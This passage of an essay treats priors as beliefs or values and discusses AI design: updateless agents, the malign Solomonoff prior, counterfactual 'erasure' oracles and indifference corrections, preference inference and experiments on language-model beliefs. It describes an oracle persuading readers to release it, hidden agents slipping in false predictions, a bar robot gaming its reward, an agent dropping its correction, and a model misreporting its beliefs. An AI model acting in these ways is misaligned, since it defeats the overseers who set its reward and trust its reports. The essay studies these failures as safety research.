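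Scientists also want predictions before they have settled their ethics. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) applies anthropic rules to life elsewhere, and notes that the self-indication assumption tends to raise estimates of the universe's population. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues that if we should expect a crowded universe and yet see nobody, something may be suppressing observers, which gives some support to the hypothesis that destructive "infections" spread between civilizations. An astronomer who asks whether this hypothesis is true is asking about the physical universe, so it would be strange to tell her that the answer depends on whether she prefers total or average wellbeing.

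But the rules that give her an answer are hard to trust. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* describes a "presumptuous archeologist" who finds overwhelming evidence that quintillions of Neanderthals once lived. Under the self-sampling assumption, he should reject this evidence if Neanderthals belong to his reference class, because a random member of that class would almost certainly be a Neanderthal, and he is not. With one quintillion Neanderthals and 100 billion humans, the evidence would have to overcome odds of ten million to one.

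Matolcsi's scheme of divided care gives milder results. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, scientists have two equally plausible theories, each with a million real worlds. Under the first theory all of these worlds can support life, and under the second only one can. The self-indication assumption gives the second theory a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi reserves some care for the living worlds under each theory, however few there are, and would bet as if the second theory had a probability of about 8%. This seems more sensible, but he made up the weights behind that figure, and a physicist with other values would get a different one.

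One can also admit the gap in anthropic probabilities without using values to fill it. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that there is no rationally compelling way to set purely self-locating credences, so the presumptuous philosopher is mistaken whatever method he used to set his own. On this view, the astronomer can still learn from her telescope, but she can't infer from her own existence how many observers there are.

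### Unlikely, or less important?

Some hypotheses about where we are would undermine everything else we believe. We can respond to such a hypothesis by saying that we are probably not in the situation it describes, or that we care less about what happens there. These responses have different drawbacks.

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", can be read either way. It extends the universal prior from worlds to moments of experience. A program must describe a world and then pick out one moment in it, and longer programs get less weight. In Matolcsi's case, the program would contain the laws of nature and a pointer to where he is. The weights add up to a finite total even if there are infinitely many observers, which neither sampling rule can guarantee.

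Suppose that a million identical people wake in numbered rooms, that the shortest way to pick one out is by room number, and that each extra binary digit in the number halves that person's weight. In binary, 1 has one digit and 1,000,000 has twenty, so the first person gets about half a million times the weight of the last. If the weights are credences, each person should believe there is about a 50% chance that they are in one of the first 1,023 rooms. If they all bet on this at even money, about 999,000 of them will lose.

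If the weights are degrees of care, nobody has to expect a low room number. But then a scratch in room 1 may matter more than a death in room 1,000,000. Someone who chose the weights herself can make an exception for room numbers, as she can for golden obelisks. However, each exception takes her further from the rule that kept the total finite.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a Boltzmann brain as matter that randomly assembles into an exact human brain for a moment, complete with false memories. If the universe lasts long enough, such brains may vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and simple counting implies that you are one. But then you have no reason to trust your memories of the physics that led you to this conclusion. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability.

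*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that a cosmology with many Boltzmann brains doesn't imply that you are probably one unless you add a self-locating rule. Some cosmologists reject any model that predicts too many of these brains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) disagrees with these cosmologists, arguing that observers with a universal prior will regard themselves as ordinary even if they know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

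An agent who thinks only about policies can more easily disregard Boltzmann brains when it makes plans, but not when it chooses immediate pleasures. A Boltzmann brain that decides to plant a tree dissolves before it can act, so only ordinary observers affect the value of that decision, however rare they are. But suppose you can spend the next second either enjoying a daydream or working out where to plant the tree. If there are 10^30 Boltzmann brains in your exact state of mind and each one's pleasure counts fully, you should daydream, and the same reasoning applies to every second of the rest of your life.

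To avoid this, the agent has to give those brains less weight as well as notice that they can't do much. UDASSA gives them less weight because finding one accidental brain in an endless future usually takes a very long program. But a program that has already picked out an ordinary observer may need only a few more instructions to find the first accidental copy of her brain. Saying "I care less" also doesn't solve Carroll's problem, since it gives the agent no reason to think her memories of physics are true.

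Simulations are harder to dismiss, because people inside one might live full lives. *Probabilities are not the right concept* observes that we seem to live in the short period when a species either spreads to other planets or dies out. Few minds live through such a period naturally, but a civilization that had spread across its galaxy could simulate a great many minds that think they are living through one. Even a small chance that some civilization devotes a small share of its resources to this would make the simulated minds far more numerous. Many of the simulations might be brief and contain only one person, in which case even the chance of rain outside depends on who is running them. Matolcsi therefore gives everyday probabilities assuming that we aren't in a simulation.

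He can defend this without caring less about simulated people. Suppose that for every unsimulated version of you there are 1,000 simulated ones, and that the unsimulated version can do a million units of good while each simulated one can do one unit. Choosing the act that is best for the unsimulated version gains a million units and loses at most 1,000. Someone who is 99.9% confident that she is simulated can reach the same decision by ordinary expected utility, since a 0.1% chance of doing a million units of good is worth far more than a 99.9% chance of doing one unit.

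The two ways of dismissing simulations can lead someone to treat the people in them differently. Suppose a programmer finds that a simulation she is running contains 1,000 people in pain, and that she can relieve it by making some sacrifice. If she had dismissed the simulation argument because she thought she was probably not simulated, she has no reason to discount their pain. But if she had dismissed it by giving each simulated person a thousandth of her usual care, then all 1,000 together matter to her as much as one person outside.

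## If the prior is a value, what must an AI's designers specify?

Anyone who builds an AI has to choose some of these weights, even without deciding what they mean. Designers usually worry most about the utility function, because a capable machine with the wrong goal could do great harm. But if the prior is also part of what an agent values, the wrong prior can give a machine the wrong goal even when its utility function is exactly right.

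Suppose designers give an updateless AI the correct utility function but the wrong prior. They meant to give our world a weight of 0.9 and some other possible world 0.1, but the AI gives ours 0.001 and the other 0.999. In most decisions, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated, so the error does no harm. But if something like Omega in the other world rewards the AI there for what it would do here, the AI will sacrifice almost 999 units of good in our world for one unit there, no matter how sure it is that it lives in ours. By the umbrella recipe, it acts just like an AI with the designers' intended prior and a wrong utility function, which divides the value of everything in our world by 900 and multiplies the value of everything in the other by about 10.

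An AI that conditionalized would stop giving weight to a possible world once it saw evidence that ruled it out. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes an updateless AI as giving up value in our universe for the sake of universes that its designers know are not ours, and calls this an alignment failure because the prior "never washes out". *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* adds that an AI that is also updateless about mathematics could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

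One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked why a bad prior should be a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might also start out confident that a God who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The point is fair for errors that no observation can expose. But a Bayesian can correct other errors by conditionalizing, while an updateless agent may keep acting on the weight it gave a world long after the evidence has ruled that world out.

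Defenders of updateless agents can reasonably ask why we should build an agent that updates at all, if it would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* answers that it matters when the agent stops. An agent that learns before committing itself bases its commitments on beliefs that already exclude many imaginary worlds, so we should want AIs to keep updating at least until they know more than we do. Designers would have to prevent the AI from rewriting itself too early, or make it wary of doing so. Otherwise, it might commit itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing.

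This argument assumes that we care only about our own universe, which Garrabrant and Matolcsi would deny. But they would have no more reason to trust the AI unless its weights were close to theirs.

### Which prior should they install?

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a case where we know the correct human utility function, can build an updateless AI around it, and only have to choose its prior. A broad prior would make the AI sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in. A prior with too much knowledge built in would make it refuse bargains like Omega's that we would endorse. Our own prior is the obvious choice, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

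The AI could study people to learn what their prior is. Suppose it has narrowed the human prior down to two candidates and gives each a weight of 1/2. By the first, a cautious policy is worth 10 and a bold one −100. By the second, the cautious policy is worth 0 and the bold one 200. The bold policy averages 50 and the cautious one 5, so an AI that had to commit now would choose the bold one. If the first candidate is ours, that choice is a catastrophe, and the AI could have avoided it by finding out which prior was ours before it chose. Demski concludes that the AI should update on this question even if it is updateless about others.

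Designers who can't settle on one prior could give the agent a set of them. Infra-Bayesian agents work roughly this way, judging each policy by the least favorable distribution in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for such agents over ordinary reinforcement learners. Designers would still have to decide what goes into the set, and a world included only for safety can determine the whole policy if it is bad enough.

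### Choosing a programming language

Solomonoff's universal prior derives the weights from the lengths of programs, but the designers must still choose the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Suppose one world's program is 40 bits shorter on one machine than on another, while a rival world's program is the same length on both. Switching machines then changes the first world's weight relative to its rival by a factor of about a trillion. Evidence can eventually outweigh that factor for an AI that conditionalizes, but an updateless AI keeps it in every decision that links the two worlds. If the updateless AI's weights measure how much it cares about each world, its designers make a major ethical choice when they choose the machine.

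Every such machine also gives zero weight to worlds that no program can compute. *Probabilities are not the right concept* describes a puzzle of Dai's in which trustworthy aliens tell us they have a device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. An AI with the universal prior gives no weight to worlds where the aliens are right. If the weights measure how much the AI cares about each world, it doesn't care what happens in those worlds.

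The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside the universal prior's hypotheses could influence its predictions. Suppose an AI uses this prior to predict what a camera will record, and people make important decisions based on the AI's predictions. The correct program for the camera's data contains the laws of physics and the camera's location, which takes many bits to specify because the universe is so large. A rival program contains the rules of some simple universe, perhaps a grid like the Game of Life, and a short instruction for reading data from one place in it.

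If intelligent life spreads through that simple universe, its inhabitants may realize that a short program could produce their world, and that someone elsewhere might be using the universal prior. They could work out which places a short instruction would be likely to read, and write their best predictions of our camera's data there. The program stays short because the inhabitants find the camera themselves. They would predict accurately until their program had gained enough weight, and make a false prediction when it would change a decision they cared about. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers it likely that a great many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will be able to influence the prior.

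Christiano thought programs like this might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight. If the honest program needs 50 bits to locate the camera, that alone reduces its weight by a factor of about 10^15. Accurate predictions wouldn't raise its weight relative to the competing programs, because they would make the same predictions.

The argument's doubtful step is the claim that the inhabitants could control what they write. If the machine records its output on a separate tape, nothing in their world shows which events end up on the tape. They can infer only that the output has matched somebody's data so far, so the best way to keep it matching may be to carry on as normal. A defender can reply that the inhabitants don't need to be sure, because they could write in many likely places at once and would probably do better than by acting at random.

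A designer who thinks the weights are beliefs can't lower them for these programs just because the programs are dangerous, since that would be wishful thinking, but one who thinks the weights measure care can decide to care less about whatever the programs describe. Matolcsi takes a similar view in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, where he expects that any formally defined distribution will be open to tricks and that avoiding them requires judgment. But the designer would still have to tell the AI how to recognize the programs to discount, and programs that contain schemers aren't labeled as such in their code.

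### An answer that nobody reads

Designers can also exchange belief for preference deliberately. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that considers the coin fair but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet then costs it nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove the general result. Let Z be an event that the agent can't make more or less likely. If the agent receives a constant *c* when Z happens and its usual reward *R* otherwise, its expected reward is:

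*c* × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × E(*R*, given that Z does not happen)

The agent's choices affect only the last factor, which an agent certain that Z won't happen would also maximize. The two agents therefore always choose alike. This goes further than the umbrella recipe, which can make the probability of rain as small as we like but not zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies this to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. Such an AI can still affect the world through its readers, and a clever enough answer might persuade them to release it. In the proposed design, an automatic system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer for accuracy. The authors call this an erasure. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then can people read the answer. The reward is:

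*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity to predict, and *o* is the oracle's answer. The score *S* could be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle does best by stating what it expects *F* to be if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by tricking readers, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

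Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions people read could instead predict 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The trained network's error fell to zero in the erasure cases but not when people could read its predictions, as intended.

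If one answer in a hundred is erased, this oracle can be 99% sure that people will read its answer, yet it answers as though nobody will. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from its answers would be mistaken.

The design also restricts how people may behave. If they want to know whether a treatment works, they must be prepared to test it even when they haven't seen the answer. And they mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, or the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

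*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows in a diagram that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because that world has no effect on its reward. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke change what the oracle gains in each case, while the variant changes the world the system plans for, but both designs are meant to produce the same kind of answer.

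### When the agent can affect the event

The exchange fails if the oracle can influence whether an erasure happens. With the score −(*F* − *o*)², an erasure can only lower the oracle's score, so the oracle has a reason to make sure someone reads its answer. If the designers add 100 to every score, which makes no difference as long as erasures are outside the oracle's control, it has a reason to cause them. An oracle that was certain of an erasure would do neither. As in Drèze's archer example, influence over a state can reveal a difference between belief and value that bets alone can't.

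Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 each time it asks for identification and each time a human finds that it made a mistake at the door. The human checks 1% of customers and corrects any wrong wristbands. Half the customers are adults, and every customer has a 2/3 chance of appearing to be in their true age group.

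| Who gets a wristband | Expected reward at the door | Expected reward at the bar | Total | Total with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who look adult | −0.003 | 0.5 | 0.497 | −0.003 |
| Everyone | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | −0.005 |

Without a correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The correction is an adjustment to its reward, made between the two jobs. It equals the reward the robot could have expected if only the door reward counted, minus the reward it now expects at the bar. Each wristband adds 1 to the robot's reward at the bar but subtracts 1 beforehand, so the robot gains nothing by handing out more. The correction has already been made by the time the robot reaches the bar, so serving people with wristbands is still its best option.

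The correction has to use the robot's own expectations, even if they are wrong. Suppose the designers deduct only 0.9 for a wristband from which the robot expects to gain 1. Giving everyone a wristband is then worth about 0.095 to the robot, compared with 0.047 for being selective, so it again prefers to give everyone one. To calculate the right deduction, the designers must apply the robot's probabilities to two different reward functions. They therefore need the probabilities as separate numbers, not just a stored list of probabilities already multiplied by rewards.

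Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to preserve it. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full amount, which gives the robot a small incentive to keep the correction.

Designers can also make the robot's rewards depend on an event it can't affect. If its rewards count only when a human checks the customer, the robot acts as though the human always checks. Extra wristbands are then useless to it, because whenever the rewards count, the human removes those wristbands before the robot reaches the bar. Giving wristbands only to people who look adult is worth 1/6 per checked customer, while giving them to everyone is worth nothing.

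### Serving two people

The economist John Harsanyi argued that an agent acting for several people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that this rule fails when the people have different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

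If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this plan, but no robot with fixed weights will carry it out. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives one person the whole cake whatever the color.

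Critch's theorem concerns policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other, by their own lights. After the robot makes an observation *o*, such a policy chooses the act with the highest value of:

*w*(A) × P_A(*o*) × E_A(U_A) + *w*(B) × P_B(*o*) × E_B(U_B)

The *w*'s are the starting weights, and P, E and U are each person's probabilities, expectations and utilities. The robot judges what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start out equal and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

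These weights measure how much each person's interests count, yet they change exactly as credences do. Critch's proof treats them as credences in two complete outlooks. Either Alice has both the right view of how the world works and the right utility function, or Bob does. Critch suggests that someone who acted this way might feel they had answered a moral question by observing the world.

If Alice gives each of ten observed results a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives each 0.5, her weight grows by a factor of about 357 relative to his. The robot may then almost ignore Bob because he is bad at predicting its observations, even though his needs haven't changed. In return, he gets a policy that looked better to him at the start than any alternative Alice would have accepted.

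*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a cleaner version of the proof and recovers Harsanyi's fixed weights when the two people have the same beliefs. The theorem assumes that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind. It also doesn't determine the starting weights, and even a policy that gives Alice all the weight is Pareto optimal. Critch warns that people may misreport their beliefs to get a better deal.

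Alice and Bob generally can't avoid all this by agreeing on a joint probability and a joint utility function, as the economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995. Suppose that the members of a group all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group prefers one act to another whenever every member does. If the members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, the group's preferences must be the same as one member's.

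In the cake example, if the starting weights are equal, the best policy ranks divisions of a red cake by 0.9 of Alice's utility plus 0.1 of Bob's, and reverses these shares for a green one. No single utility function fits both colors, whatever probability the group gives to red. A state-dependent utility function does fit, but then, as in the umbrella example, the group's probability of red could be anything between 0 and 1, so the robot's choices don't reveal any opinion of its own about the color.

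### Should the robot settle the disagreement?

Alice and Bob both like the plan to give the cake to whoever was right about the color, but for incompatible reasons. Suppose an outsider thinks the probability of red is *r*. The outsider then expects Alice to get 30*r* and Bob to get 30(1 − *r*), which add up to 30. Splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. So whatever the outsider believes about the color, the plan seems to leave them with 10 less in total.

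In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler compared unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs to a duel that both men accept because each is confident of winning. They proposed that a group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities.

The plan looks much better if the numbers measure how much Alice and Bob care about each world. Alice cares nine times as much about worlds with a red cake as about worlds with a green one, and the reverse is true for Bob. Each trades away cake in the worlds they care less about for more cake in the worlds they care most about. Neither has made a mistake, and Bob has no reason to regret the deal when the cake turns out to be red, because he still cares mainly about the green worlds.

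The same preferences can therefore describe a wasteful bet or a sensible trade, and the designer can't tell which from Alice's and Bob's choices alone. It would help to ask Alice whether she would change her number if she knew everything Bob knows, and whether she would want the robot to act on the new one. If so, she is treating the disagreement as one of fact, and the robot should help them share their evidence before it holds them to a bet. Critch suggests that people might even trade information for a larger say in what the machine does. Sharing evidence first is clearly right when the disagreement is about the color of a cake. It is less clearly right for weights on universes that nobody can observe, where Alice and Bob might share all their evidence and still disagree. A trade between their priorities may then be the fairest option a designer can offer.

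The same question arises when an AI serves only one person. In an assistance game, an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences while still learning what they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that the human and the AI may have different beliefs about the world, and so may value the same act differently even if they share a goal. The paper does not settle how the AI should keep updating its beliefs.

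Suppose a woman tells her robot to pack for rain, but the robot has seen a better forecast, which predicts sunshine. If she asked because she expects rain, she will probably be glad if it packs for sunshine instead. But if she knows the forecast and cares more about being prepared in case it rains, a robot that packs for sunshine has replaced her goal with its own.

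## Can belief and preference be told apart in a learned system?

A robot that can't tell why its owner wants to pack for rain can ask her, but designers often want machines to work out people's goals by watching them. They would also like to work out a machine's goals this way. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that explains the observed behavior. A reward function gives a number to every action in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for the behavior that produces the most reward.

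Many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. Some differ only in their zero point or unit, as utilities can, and this is harmless. Other differences matter more. For example, someone who walks through a park on her way to work may like the park, or she may just be taking the shortest route. An observer could find out which by watching her in a town where walking through a park takes her out of her way.

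Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described an ambiguity that may remain however many towns the observer visits. It arises because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behavior, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both parts. For example, a chess player who keeps losing could fit any of these descriptions:

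| Description | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | To win | Badly |
| Rational | To make exactly the moves he makes | Takes the move with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly the moves he makes | Takes the move with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing; every move has a reward of 0 | Makes these moves whatever the rewards are |
| Reversed | To lose | Makes the mistakes of the plausible player, but aimed at losing |

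The simplest description of the player is not necessarily the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any planner and reward function that fit the player together determine his moves, so no such pair can be much simpler than a list of what he would do in each position. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent descriptions add only a few instructions to that list, so they are about as simple as possible. The plausible description also has to record how strong each of his biases is, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, takes a lot of extra information. The reversed description only adds two minus signs to the plausible one, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether he wants to win or lose.

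Some programming languages make the plausible description very short, but choosing one of them for that reason would require already knowing the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People judge one another's motives fairly consistently, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

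### When the person is misinformed

False beliefs can cause the same problem even when someone plans perfectly. Suppose the left button on a drinks machine gives tea and the right gives coffee, and a visitor presses the left one. Either she wants tea, or she wants coffee and has the buttons mixed up.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, handled such cases by inferring people's beliefs about how their actions affect the world. An observer can also infer beliefs and goals together. Suppose the observer thinks visitors are equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that 90% of them know the buttons. Before the visitor presses left, the probability that she is an informed tea drinker is 0.45, and the probability that she is a confused coffee drinker is 0.05. Only these two kinds of visitor would press left, so once she does, the observer should be 90% sure that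 she wants tea. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for this joint inference, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Under that assumption, the observer would be certain that she wants tea.

The observer needs some basis for the 90% other than her button press. But the observer could ask her to fetch a coffee for a colleague. If she presses the left button again, she has the buttons mixed up and was trying to get coffee the first time.

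### Recovering a model by changing the goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They use an agent's behavior and goals to find a model of its environment, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and the model and finds the goal.

The assumed environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes. An observer can give the agent goals with up to *n* steps. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

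Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of opening a stiff door each time it pushes. The observer asks it to push ten times and lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing. When *r* is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. When *r* is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" as *r* goes from 2 to 3, so the observer can infer that the chance of opening the door on each push is between about 0.26 and 0.36, a range that narrows if the goals involve more pushes.

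If *P* is the true chance of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the limit is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. The estimates are less useful for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the limit for 101 steps is about 0.015, so the observer can't tell a 1% risk from no risk.

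An observer needs goals with several steps to recover an agent's probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect at one-step goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. An agent with a single fixed preference reveals only likelihood multiplied by importance. But when the observer sets the goal, success counts the same however it comes about, so the agent switches between options based only on which is more likely.

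Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, choose partly at random, or are less general.

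The theorem is about what an observer can extract from an agent's behavior. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows. They also describe a variant for agents with false beliefs. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible, judged by its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model. In the drinks machine example, the procedure would reveal that the confused visitor thinks the left button gives coffee.

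The variant works only if the agent adopts the goals it is given. A visitor who knows the buttons but dislikes her colleague might bring him tea on purpose, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she was confused. An assigned goal therefore serves the same purpose as Matolcsi's happy planet, as a prize whose value is supposed to stay constant. Its advantage over the planet is that the observer can check how often the agent achieves its goals. An agent that succeeds at many long tasks can't be badly wrong about the events those tasks depend on.

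### Utilities in language models

A language model is easier to study than a person because it can answer thousands of questions about what it would prefer. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer.

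Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues fit a bell curve of utilities to each outcome instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers *x* about 84% of the time. These curves fit larger models' preferences better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

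Mazeika and colleagues then tested the models on lotteries. In some, the probabilities were given, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In others, the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", where the winner could be any of several candidates. In both cases, the utility of the lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as the models became more capable.

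The lotteries without stated probabilities are more interesting here because they depend on the model's beliefs. Suppose a model gives one candidate's victory a utility of 10, another's a utility of 2, and the news that one of the two has won a utility of 7. If the model is averaging, it must give the first candidate a weight of 5/8. This is like Jeffrey's ranking of news, which doesn't fully determine the probabilities. Lotteries with stated probabilities help because they show how far apart the model's utilities are without relying on its own beliefs. But Mazeika and colleagues used the lotteries to test whether models average in this way, not to recover their credences.

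"Utility Engineering" also asks models which state of the world they prefer, given what each description *implies*, so their answers can mix belief with value. The paper calculates that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. That may be a shocking preference, but the model's ranking also depends on what else it infers from each description, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much the model values each life.

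Answers to such questions may also tell us little about what a model would do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but many answers still differ from what the utilities predict.

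### Stated odds and actual choices

A language model can also state a probability, which an observer can compare with its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have an illness. In separate conversations, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical problems.

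A model's stated probabilities can be checked against its choices without assuming anything about how bad it considers each kind of mistake. The choices provably fit some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities if two conditions hold. First, as the stated probability of illness rises, the choices must move towards the actions that are better for ill patients. Second, once we know the stated probability, knowing the model's choice must not help us predict whether the patient is ill. A model violates the second condition if it gives two groups of patients the same 30% risk but diagnoses the illness more often in the group that turns out to be sicker. It must have picked up something about those patients that its stated probability leaves out.

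All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed the condition about extra information. The failures were fairly small for the stronger models. Knowing a model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5 or 6% for the others. The models did better on the other condition, with results in 15 of the 16 combinations consistent with choices that changed in the right direction as the stated risk changed.

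These tests must assume that the utility of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise, a model's utility function could reward whatever the model chose for each patient, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's rational description. A model might also diagnose older patients more readily because its utility function penalizes missing their illnesses more. If older patients are more likely to be ill, its choices will appear to reflect extra knowledge. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation of behavior can distinguish this preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as a belief. They also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass the tests.

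In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could represent a model's belief in each case. They gave nine models 500 cases each in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, all in separate prompts. They inferred one hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

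For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80 and 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve them. For these models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful as a number inferred from all the other answers.

Twelve of the decisions came with instructions about the stakes, grouped into sets that a risk-neutral agent should treat alike. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability is above a third, that acting is a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, or that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models responded differently to the three versions, and often placed a bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which Smolin and Wilder plot this comparison, came closest to acting at the probability threshold the instructions implied.

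Like Richens and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder change what the agent is supposed to want and look for something that stays the same. Their results are good evidence that the hidden number behaves like a belief, because a mere liking for one answer shouldn't adjust so neatly to the stakes. But the models were following instructions about what to value, so the experiment shows little about what they value without instructions. Smolin and Wilder also note that a skeptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

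The probability a model reports also depends partly on the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Someone who wants to know what an agent believed when it acted should therefore question the agent within that same run.

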